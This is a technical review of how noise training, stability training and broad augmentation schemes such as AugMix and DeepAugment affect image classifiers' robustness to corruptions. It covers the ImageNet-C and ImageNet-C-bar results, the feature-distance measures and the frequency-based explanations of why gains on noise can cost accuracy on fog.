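Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, kept part of every image clean instead of keeping half of the images clean. Their method, Patch Gaussian, adds Gaussian noise only inside a square around a random point in the image. For ResNet-50, the side of the square varied up to 250 pixels and σ from 0 to 1. A very large square amounts to noise on the whole image. Very strong noise in a small square destroys everything inside it, much like the augmentation method Cutout, which blanks out a patch.

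On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 75.3 to 71.4, and from 76.3 to 73.6 when the noise corruptions were excluded. Adding noise to the whole image lowered it less, to 73.9 and 75.4. But the whole-image noise was very weak, with σ drawn from between 0 and 0.1, so this result is not strong evidence that ordinary noise training hardly transfers to other corruptions.

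The noise was weak because of how Lopes and colleagues chose their settings. Among networks with a clean accuracy of at least 76.0%, they chose the one most robust to Gaussian noise. If none qualified, they chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. The whole-image network they report reached only 75.6%, so none can have qualified, and the second rule favoured noise weak enough to do little harm to clean accuracy.

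Their other results suggest that stronger noise would have transferred better. On the deeper ResNet-200, raising the limit on whole-image σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the mCE without noise corruptions from 67.8 to 66.5, but also reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Lowering the accuracy floor for Patch Gaussian on ResNet-50 reduced the same score from 73.6 to 71.8.

The next table compares the experiments' accuracy in per cent before and after noise training, on clean images and on the 12 corruptions other than noise, all from the compressed files. Most of the averages over these corruptions come from the papers' results for single corruptions.

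| Experiment | Noise in training | Clean images | 12 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-50 | half of the images, σ = 0.5 | 76.1 → 75.9 | 42.3 → 47.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues, InceptionV3 | half of the images, σ = 0.4 | 77.2 → 78.1 | 42.0 → 46.9 |
| Ford and colleagues, InceptionV3 | every image, σ from 0 to 0.4 | 75.9 → 74.2 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| Lopes and colleagues, ResNet-50 | a patch of every image, σ from 0 to 1 | 76.4 → 76.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |
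| Lopes and colleagues, ResNet-50 | every whole image, σ from 0 to 0.1 | 76.4 → 75.6 | 41.5 → 42.3 |

Transfer is smallest where the noise is weakest. The rows use different networks and training schedules, so the table can't isolate the effect of σ, but the pattern fits the sweep that Rusak and colleagues ran on a single network.

### Stability training

Noise training asks a network to name the object in a noisy picture. Stability training asks only that the network give the noisy picture the same answer as the clean one. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) introduced the method, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

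$$
L_0(x,y)+\alpha\sum_j p_j(x)\,\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')} .
$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary loss on the clean image $x$, $x'$ is its noisy copy, and $p_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$. The sum is zero when the network gives both images the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight α sets how much this agreement counts. Since the network learns the labels only from clean images, badly chosen noise should do less harm to clean accuracy.

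Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with stability training for five passes through the data, using uniform noise of at most 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 and the same three values for the stability weight α. All nine combinations raised the mean corruption error (mCE), and the networks did not improve even on other kinds of noise. But the training noise was very weak. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, which is below the mildest Gaussian noise in the benchmark (0.08) and about a ninth of the 0.5 that worked best for Rusak and colleagues. The small α and short training may also have contributed to the poor results.

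Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, searched more widely, with σ from 0.01 to 1 and α from 0.01 to 10. They compared stability training with ordinary noise training, using ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. The best network trained with noise on every image beat stability training only near σ = 0.05, the test level they had picked as realistic, and did worse at other levels. Using clean images for half of the training reduced the harm from bad settings but also lowered peak performance.

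Badly tuned noise training could ruin a network, while the results of stability training varied much less. Laermann and colleagues therefore prefer stability training when the test noise is unknown. It needs more memory, because the computer has to hold the outputs for both the clean and the noisy version of each image.

### What to tune

If grain is the only problem for the developer with the night camera and she can measure its strength, she should train on those levels, since matching the test noise exactly gave the highest accuracy on noisy images. If she also expects blur, frost or compression, she should try stronger noise, up to σ = 0.5 or beyond for photographs of ordinary size. For tiny images like those in CIFAR-10, a search should start nearer 0.1.

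She should fine-tune a trained network and keep about half of each batch clean. Half is a sound default, but no experiment here compares enough shares to show that it is best. To choose σ, she needs corruptions that will not appear in her final test, such as the four extra ones Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning. She should check the result on each corruption as well as the average, because a large gain on noise can hide a loss on fog.

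Her test pictures should also go through the same compression as the camera's real output. If Ford and colleagues had tested their network only on uncompressed images, they would have judged it far more robust to noise. A noise generator can wait until all this is in place, because it helps little with corruptions other than noise. Stylised images or AugMix are likely to help more with those.

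## How similar must training and test corruptions be?

Training on noise helped Rusak and colleagues' network handle frosted-glass corruption but not fog. To explain such differences, Mintun and colleagues propose that training on altered images helps with a corruption if some of the alterations resemble it, even when the corruption itself is absent from training.

The first experiment tested networks on motion blur in CIFAR-10 images. Each network trained on images made by overlaying several randomly altered copies of a picture, using one simple kind of alteration, such as shifting the picture or changing its colours. None of the alterations was a blur, but the networks trained on geometric changes still did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images. Colour changes brought no gain. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture smears it, much as a moving camera does. A researcher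 can therefore leave motion blur out of training, in line with the ImageNet-C rules, and still train on something very close to it.

### A distance between transformations

Comparing pixels would be a poor way to measure this resemblance, because two random patterns of the same noise differ at almost every pixel. Mintun and colleagues compared features instead, meaning the numbers in a network's last layer before the class scores. They took the features from WideResNet-40-2, a 40-layer relative of ResNet, after training it on CIFAR-10 with only the standard cropping and mirroring. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to the features:

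$$
f(t)=\mathbb E_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].
$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, and the average runs over 100 images. Two transformations are similar if they shift the features in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same amount.

An augmentation scheme contains many transformations, so it forms a cloud of points in this space, and a corruption forms another. An obvious way to compare the clouds is to measure the distance between their averages:

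$$
d_{\text{mean}}=\big\lVert\,\mathbb E_{a}[f(a)]-\mathbb E_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\rVert ,
$$

where $a$ is a random augmentation and $c$ a random instance of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues propose the minimal sample distance (MSD) instead. It runs from the average corruption to the single closest augmentation in a large sample $A$:

$$
d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb E_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert .
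$$

Suppose that in a space with two features, impulse noise shifts the features by (10, 0) and motion blur shifts them by (0, 10). A training set with 5% impulse noise and 95% motion blur has its average at (0.5, 9.5). This average is 13.4 away from impulse noise, almost as far as motion blur alone, which is 14.1 away. But the MSD is zero because some training images contain impulse noise.

### A small share of similar images is enough

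Mintun and colleagues tried this mixture on real networks, training on images with either impulse noise or motion blur in varying proportions and testing on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the test error and the MSD both stayed low until almost none was left. Their explanation is that networks can often memorise rare training examples.

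In a second experiment, Mintun and colleagues tested how much the frequency of similar images matters in a realistic scheme. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, ranked them by closeness to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, and trained networks on small fixed subsets. Training on about 1,000 random transformations matched full AugMix training, which normally uses about 5 million different ones. Training on just the 100 or so closest transformations beat full AugMix, but only by about one percentage point. Training on the least similar ones gave results about five points worse.

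Having some training images that resemble the test corruption therefore matters much more than having many. This fits the success of noise training that leaves half of each batch clean. It also means a developer can add images resembling a second corruption without losing much accuracy on the one she already expects.

### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

To test the rule more widely, Mintun and colleagues took nine simple operations from AugMix, five geometric and four affecting colour. They used every subset of the nine as an augmentation scheme, giving 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme, measured its error on each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and calculated the MSD from 100,000 sampled augmentations.

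They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between distance and error. This correlation equals 1 if ranking the schemes by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The highest values were 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, and Gaussian noise had 0.76. The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features represent brightness poorly, because brightness is a single property that varies greatly between images.

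Fog was a partial exception. Distance and error on fog had a correlation of 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but distance did not predict the fog error of AutoAugment, a set of augmentations that an automatic search chose for accuracy on clean images.

Solarising an image, which inverts its bright pixels, can insert isolated bright spots as impulse noise does. Schemes that included this operation came much closer to impulse noise but no closer to motion blur. Schemes that included sideways shifts came closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a square, came close to frosted-glass blur as well as to the noise corruptions. The benchmark creates frosted-glass blur by randomly swapping nearby pixels, so the result is partly a kind of noise. This probably explains why ordinary Gaussian noise training also helped so much with frosted-glass blur.

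### AugMix and DeepAugment

If a few similar images are enough, a scheme with many different alterations should be similar to more corruptions than a scheme with only one. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, had designed their method for this kind of variety. AugMix starts three chains from the same photograph. Each chain applies one to three random operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels. The method blends the three results with random weights and then blends in the original:

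$$
x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1 .
$$

Here $c_i$ is a chain, and $w_i$ and $m$ are random weights between 0 and 1. A long chain alone can distort a picture beyond recognition, but blending keeps the result close to the original. The loss also includes a consistency term, like the one in stability training, applied to the original and two mixed versions.

Hendrycks et al. tested the components of AugMix on CIFAR-10-C. Training on random chains of augmentations, without blending, lowered the error of a Wide ResNet from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and then adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4.

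*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which makes stranger changes. It passes each photograph through a network that outputs images, such as a network built for compression or for sharpening small pictures. As the network processes the photograph, DeepAugment randomly damages it, for example by setting some of the network's weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but with unusual distortions of colour and texture. The classifier then trains on the clean photographs and two distorted copies of the whole collection.

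Both groups describe their augmentations as disjoint from the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and the names don't overlap. But blending shifted or sheared copies of a photograph can produce something close to motion or defocus blur, so AugMix's gains on blur may come partly from this similarity between training and test images. Checking whether the gains would hold on less familiar corruptions required a new test.

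### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), a benchmark of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, and produced each at ten severities that people could still interpret. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities. They kept only candidates on which a standard network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this rule, the search for dissimilar corruptions might have picked the most destructive ones.

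The researchers measured the distance from each corruption in a candidate to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C, using the distance between averages because they were comparing corruptions with other corruptions. The ten that contributed most to the distance formed the new benchmark. They include checkerboards, sparkles, wave patterns, several unusual kinds of noise, and the distortion seen through rippling water. The researchers fixed this procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed, so their choice of corruptions did not depend on which methods failed on them.

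The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-50. The last column shows how much of each method's improvement over the baseline on ImageNet-C remained on the new set.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Adversarial noise, 3x3 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
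| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method had a higher error on the new set. Mintun and colleagues compare the methods by the size of this increase, which is 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and DeepAugment with AugMix. But Patch Gaussian had 8.8 points of improvement to lose and kept 1.1, while DeepAugment with AugMix had 17.1 and kept 9.4. By the share kept, the two noise methods and stylised images did worst, and the four broader schemes each kept more than half. (AutoAugment's share is the least certain, because its improvements were only 3.1 and 2.0 points.)

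Adversarial noise training looks weaker still in the results for individual corruptions. Its error on blue noise, an evenly scattered grain, fell from 68.6% to 35.8%. Its error also fell on two wave patterns, but rose from 49.4% to 56.9% on checkerboards and from 37.5% to 41.0% on brown noise, which forms broad, cloudy patches. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise resembles impulse noise and may be in the benchmark only because their distance measure did not capture the similarity. Averaged over the other nine corruptions, adversarial noise training reduces error by 0.6 points from the baseline, while DeepAugment with AugMix reduces it by 6.7 points.

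Even the broad schemes helped much more with some corruptions than with others. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on a single-frequency wave pattern, but by little more than two on inverse sparkles. A benchmark with a different selection of ten corruptions could easily rank the methods differently.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation:

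| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt trained on a very large set of web images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| The same network with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| A small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three networks had a lower error on the new set, one had almost the same error, and one was about a point worse. The new corruptions are therefore not harder for every network, which makes their dissimilarity from the training corruptions a more likely reason for the losses in the first table. These results don't show that an architectural defence will always generalise better to new corruptions, because the models differ in size, training data and training method as well as structure, and none has a V1 front-end.

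### How much the correlation proves

The 512 schemes provide less evidence than 512 independent schemes would, because they all draw on the same nine operations. Each operation appears in half of the schemes, so one or two useful operations could produce much of a correlation. Schemes with more operations also tend to come closer to every corruption, which makes it hard to separate the effect of similarity from that of variety. The test used only CIFAR-10 images.

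A high correlation can also arise without any comparison between training and test images. *STAMP* (2026) presents a score that uses no data from the test conditions to predict how well models generalise. Across 27 models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.756 to 0.929 on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Those models presumably varied more than the 512 schemes did, so the correlations aren't directly comparable. But they show that some models are better than others on most corruptions, and that a predictor can succeed by identifying those models.

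An augmentation scheme's general quality can't explain why sideways shifts bring it closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise, or why geometric changes help with motion blur while colour changes don't. The mixture and subset experiments are also better evidence than the correlation, because Mintun and colleagues changed the training images directly and measured the effect on error. In another check, they didn't train the network on augmented images, but only updated its batch normalisation statistics (the averages and spreads it uses to rescale its internal signals) to fit them. The distance between augmentations and corruptions still predicted error, though less strongly, so part of the benefit of similar images may come from better-adjusted statistics rather than new filters.

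In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) found related evidence with a different network and distance. Their augmentation method, also called PRIME, mixes random filters, spatial distortions and colour changes. They made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then found the closest one to each of that photograph's 75 corrupted versions. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for clean photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose as this distance fell, from 38.1% with training on clean photographs to 48.3% with AugMix and 55.0% with PRIME. Three points can't establish a rule, but the results on blur fit the same pattern. AugMix images were closer to the blur corruptions than PRIME images were, and AugMix was more accurate on blur than PRIME trained without a consistency term.

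PRIME also shows that banning test corruptions from training can achieve little. Modas and colleagues left out additive noise because the benchmark discourages training on it, but their colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4% on a 100-class version of the benchmark. These changes replace each colour value according to a rapidly varying random curve, so neighbouring pixels of almost the same shade can end up with very different colours. After blending with the original image, the result looks like noise.

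Feature distance doesn't cover every case. Stylised images look unlike any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but training on them lowers error on that benchmark by almost six points. The salt-and-pepper and uniform noise used by Geirhos and colleagues look alike to people, yet training on one did not help with the other. Presumably the corruptions need to be similar in the network's features rather than to the human eye, though none of these studies measured the MSD between those two kinds of noise.

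### Choosing corruptions to hold out

Mintun and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about broad schemes. They argue that each simple operation can protect against many complicated corruptions that resemble it, and that dissimilar operations in the same scheme do little harm. A broad scheme is therefore more likely to contain something similar to an unforeseen corruption. The results on ImageNet-C-bar support this, though the broad methods still lost about 35 to 45% of their improvement.

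Mintun and colleagues also compare corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are small, with about ten basic operations for training and 15 corruptions for testing, so overfitting is a serious risk and researchers need to hold back some corruptions for a final test. They think the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

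Researchers still use those four extra corruptions. In *BIRD* (2025), teacher networks learn to handle the 15 main corruptions and pass their robustness on to student networks, which are then tested on the extra four. A good result on this test shows that robustness transfers to corruptions similar to those used in training. *AR2* (2025) repairs a network's weakness to one corruption and measures the effect on the others. In 96.7% of cases, the repair maintained or improved robustness to the other corruption. The harmful cases came from repairs for contrast and, once, for fog. These results are encouraging, but the corruptions all come from one benchmark, where many are similar to each other.

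*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) takes a more careful approach with a system that looks for faults in images. The system's training included zooming out and brightness changes, which were also the test conditions. The researchers therefore trained a second version without these changes and based their conclusions about robustness on it. They acknowledge that the blur and noise remaining in its training may still have helped.

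The developer with the night camera can do the same. Besides the corruptions she uses to choose σ, she should hold out one or two that look nothing like her training images, such as headlight glare. If she adds a broad scheme like AugMix, she can train a second network without the operations that most resemble her test corruptions. A large drop in accuracy on those corruptions would mean that much of the first network's robustness depended on the resemblance.

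## Why does training on noise help against some corruptions and not others?

Similarity in a network's features helps predict which corruptions the network will handle better after noise training, but it doesn't explain why the same training can make the network worse on fog. In a model small enough to solve by hand, noise training makes the model rely less on whatever the noise disturbs and therefore more on everything else, which explains much of the effect.

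### The linear case

Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, which gives $w^\top x$. During training, random noise $\delta$ with an average of zero disturbs the features. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is a table of how strongly the noise varies on each feature and how far the noises on different features vary together. The average squared error is then

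$$
\mathbb E_\delta\big[(y-w^\top(x+\delta))^2\big]=(y-w^\top x)^2-2\,(y-w^\top x)\,w^\top\mathbb E[\delta]+\mathbb E\big[(w^\top\delta)^2\big]=(y-w^\top x)^2+w^\top\Sigma w .
$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. This leaves the error on clean data plus a penalty, $w^\top\Sigma w$, which is the variance the noise adds to the output. When the noise is independent and equally strong on every feature, the penalty is $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, and training with noise is the same as ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that this equivalence is exact for linear regression, however strong the noise.

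The penalty can also be split into directions. If $u_i$ are the independent directions in which the noise varies and $\lambda_i$ is its variance along each, then

$$
w^\top\Sigma w=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w^\top u_i)^2 .
$$

Where $\lambda_i$ is zero, the penalty does not limit the model's sensitivity in that direction. The formula also depends on the noise only through its covariance, so Gaussian and uniform noise of the same variance should produce exactly the same weights.

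An invented example shows what happens when the test noise changes. Two features both equal the label, so any weights that sum to 1 give the right answer on clean data. The training noise has variance 1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, so the model has to minimise $w_1^2+0.1\,w_2^2$. The best weights are about 0.09 and 0.91.

| Weights | Output variance, training noise | Output variance, noises swapped |
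|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.827 |

Training cuts the variance to a third of what equal weights give. But if the strong noise moves to the second feature, the trained model does three times worse than the model with equal weights, because it relies on the feature that is now unreliable.

### Bishop's extension to networks

A deep network isn't linear, but a smooth one is nearly linear over a very short distance. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, used this to extend the result. He approximated the network's outputs $y_k$ near each input by their first and second derivatives, and averaged over noise of variance $\eta^2$. The error with noise then equals the error without it plus two terms. One contains the squared first derivatives. The other multiplies the second derivatives by the network's remaining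 error, and Bishop showed that it vanishes, to the order of $\eta^2$, at the weights that minimise the total. Training with noise therefore has the same solution as training on clean data with the penalty

$$
\frac{\eta^2}{2}\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_k\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big],
$$

which is large when small changes to the input $x$ move the outputs a lot.

The result holds when the noise is small, averages zero and is independent of the noise on other inputs, the training set is large, and the network is flexible enough to learn the average correct output for every input. The formula is for squared error. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, Bishop divides each squared derivative by $y_k(1-y_k)$, so the penalty on sensitivity is largest where the network is confident.

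*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) describes a version of the penalty for noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The penalty on each output $y_k$ becomes $\tfrac12\nabla y_k^\top\Sigma\,\nabla y_k$, which is the linear penalty with the network's gradient in place of the weights. This form holds if the network's remaining errors are close to zero or if its curvature along the noise roughly cancels out.

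The noise that worked best for Rusak and colleagues, at σ = 0.5, was too large to meet the first of Bishop's conditions. It was more than three times as large as the noise that makes an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabel a typical photograph. Clipping violates another condition, because clipped noise can only brighten a black pixel, by about 0.2 on average at this σ. So although Bishop's penalty is a good guide to the direction in which noise pushes a network, it can't be expected to predict how far.

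### From features to spatial frequencies

To apply this to photographs, it helps to describe them by spatial frequency instead of pixel by pixel. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequency) to fine detail (high frequency), and a calculation called the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. If the noise has the same statistics all over the image, the penalty separates into one term per frequency:

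$$
\frac12\sum_k\sum_f S(f)\,\lvert\hat g_k(f)\rvert^2 .
$$

$S(f)$ is the power of the noise at frequency $f$, and $\hat g_k(f)$ is the strength of that frequency in the gradient of output $k$ with respect to the pixels. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use the Fourier transform of this gradient to measure which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They found that these frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

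Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, so the penalty treats all frequencies alike. It still pushes a network towards low frequencies, because natural images have much more power there. In another invented example, a coarse feature equals ten times the label and a fine feature equals the label. A model that draws half of its answer from each has weights of 0.05 and 0.5. Equal noise on both features moves the best weights to about 0.10 and 0.01. A disturbance of the fine feature, such as grain, now changes the output a fiftieth as much as before, but a disturbance of the coarse feature, such as a change in broad shading, changes it twice as much.

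### Measurements on real networks

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for this trade-off in image classifiers. They first showed that networks can use fine detail that people can hardly see. Networks reached more than 50% accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet photographs with almost everything but the highest frequencies removed.

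Yin and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with networks trained with Gaussian noise on every image, with σ drawn from 0 to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 0.4 for ImageNet. To find out which frequencies cause errors, they added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to the test images and recorded the error rate, one frequency at a time. The resulting map of error rates is called a Fourier heat map. Ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made them much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. When the test images instead contained random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

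The same trade-off appears on common corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50. The corruptions were applied in memory to avoid the benchmark's extra compression. The last column is for a network trained without noise but with a low-pass filter in front of it that removes high frequencies from every image.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter |
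|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 47.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 |

Noise training raised accuracy by 25 points on Gaussian noise but lowered it by 10 on fog and 9 on contrast. On CIFAR-10 the losses were larger, with accuracy falling from 90.0% to 71.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% on contrast. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies, whereas noise has a far larger share of its power at high frequencies than a photograph does. Pixelation and most blurs also change fine detail.

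The low-pass filter supports the explanation, because simply removing high frequencies also helped with blur and harmed fog and contrast. A high-pass filter, which removes the lowest frequencies, did the reverse on ImageNet. It raised accuracy on fog to 64.6% and on contrast to 49.1%, and lowered it on Gaussian noise to 39.8%. (A V1 front-end also filters by frequency, though less crudely.)

But the low-pass filter gained only 4 points on Gaussian noise, compared with 25 for noise training, even though it lost more on fog. A different cut-off might have done better, but a gap this large suggests that noise training teaches a network to do more than ignore fine detail. Some of the noise is also at low frequencies, and the network has to separate that part from the picture.

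How much a network loses on fog also depends on how it is trained. Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half of the images, and their network lost only two points on fog and none on contrast. The clean half may have kept the network from relying so heavily on low frequencies, although the two groups of researchers also used different noise levels and applied the test corruptions differently.

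Researchers still use this grouping of corruptions. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that starts with low-frequency images and adds fine detail later. The schedule improved robustness to brightness, contrast, fog and frost but made the network more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions, the opposite of what noise training does. The method therefore also includes patches of Gaussian noise.

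### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If noise training protects the frequencies that the noise occupies, then noise concentrated at low frequencies should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency, and generated random noise with the same average strength at each one. Training on this "fog noise" made the network more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, as the theory predicts. But it made the network worse on fog at every severity:

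| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones. The first two-feature example is an extreme case of this problem. The weights sum to 1, so a disturbance that adds the same amount to both features passes unchanged to the output, whatever weights the network chooses.

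Fog also differs from fog noise in ways that their strengths at each frequency don't show. Fog noise randomly brightens some areas and darkens others, averaging out to zero, whereas fog consistently washes a picture out. The penalty $w^\top\Sigma w$ covers only random variation around the clean image, so it doesn't protect against a consistent shift. A developer whose night camera also has to work in fog would probably gain little from adding random blotches to the training images.

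In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions they could except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur and from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog. AutoAugment, without its brightness and contrast operations, raised accuracy on fog to 94.6%, so gains on noise don't always come with a loss on fog.

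Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, had more success by adding noise inside the network that matched a corruption's effects there. They recorded how the corruption changed the signals in the second layer of a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer and retrained only the later layers, using clean pictures.

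Under strong motion blur, noise with a covariance taken from the blur itself raised accuracy from 30% without noise to 64%. Noise of the same total variance but with no preferred directions reached only 29%, and noise with the right strength on each signal but no correlations between signals did no better. The direction of the noise therefore accounted for the entire gain, which makes this close to a direct test of the penalty. The protection mostly didn't carry over to other natural corruptions, which is also consistent with the penalty. However, the method requires knowing the corruption in advance, and the network and pictures were far simpler than ResNet-50 and ImageNet.

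### Same frequencies, different noise

Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise are harder for the frequency account to explain. Both disturb each pixel independently, so they spread over all frequencies. They can also be equally strong: uniform noise of width 0.6 and salt-and-pepper noise with probability 0.5 both change a mid-grey pixel by about 0.35 (root mean square). By the linear formula, training on one should protect against the other almost perfectly, yet in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on one performed near chance on the other.

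One difference is that salt-and-pepper noise depends on the picture. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* works out what follows from this. If each pixel turns black or white with probability $p$, the average loss $L$ on noisy images is approximately

$$
L(x)+p\,\big(\tfrac12-x\big)^{\!\top}\nabla L(x)+\frac p2\sum_i H_{ii}\big(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2\big),
$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. For Gaussian noise the middle term is absent, and the curvature of every pixel counts equally. With salt-and-pepper noise, black and white pixels count twice as much as mid-grey ones.

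The middle term represents the effect of lowering the image's contrast. On average, salt-and-pepper noise moves every pixel a fraction $p$ of the way to mid-grey, which lowers the contrast by that fraction, so the noise is partly a loss of contrast. The paper interprets the term as a penalty on the gradient, but the term can be negative, and only its upper bound contains the size of the gradient.

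These differences are too small to explain what Geirhos and colleagues found. The curvature weights of clean pixels differ by at most 9% at the 30% contrast of their images. The loss of contrast could have hurt a network trained on uniform noise when it was tested on salt-and-pepper noise. It can't explain why the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise, because that network also trained on images at the full 30% contrast.

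The terms that the approximation drops depend on the whole distribution of the noise. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) showed that a network trained with noise in effect learns a blurred version of the correct answers, and that the full probability distribution of the noise determines the shape of the blur. For many kinds of noise, but not all, this is close to a simple smoothing penalty. The network's nonlinearity also matters. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) finds that, in a simple nonlinear model, noise acts like a weighted ridge penalty combined with a change to the model's activation function, the nonlinear step it applies to its signals.

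A nonlinear network can use tricks that suit one distribution only. In the salt-and-pepper images, every fully black or white pixel was certain to be noise and every other pixel was exactly right. Take a patch of nine pixels with a true value of 0.5, three of which have turned white. Their average is 0.67, but a rule that discards extreme values recovers 0.5 exactly. Under uniform noise that rule is of little use, because nearly every pixel is slightly wrong and the best remedy is to average them. Geirhos and colleagues did not examine which rules their networks had learned, so this is only a plausible explanation. (Changes inside noise-trained networks, layer by layer, are a separate line of research.)

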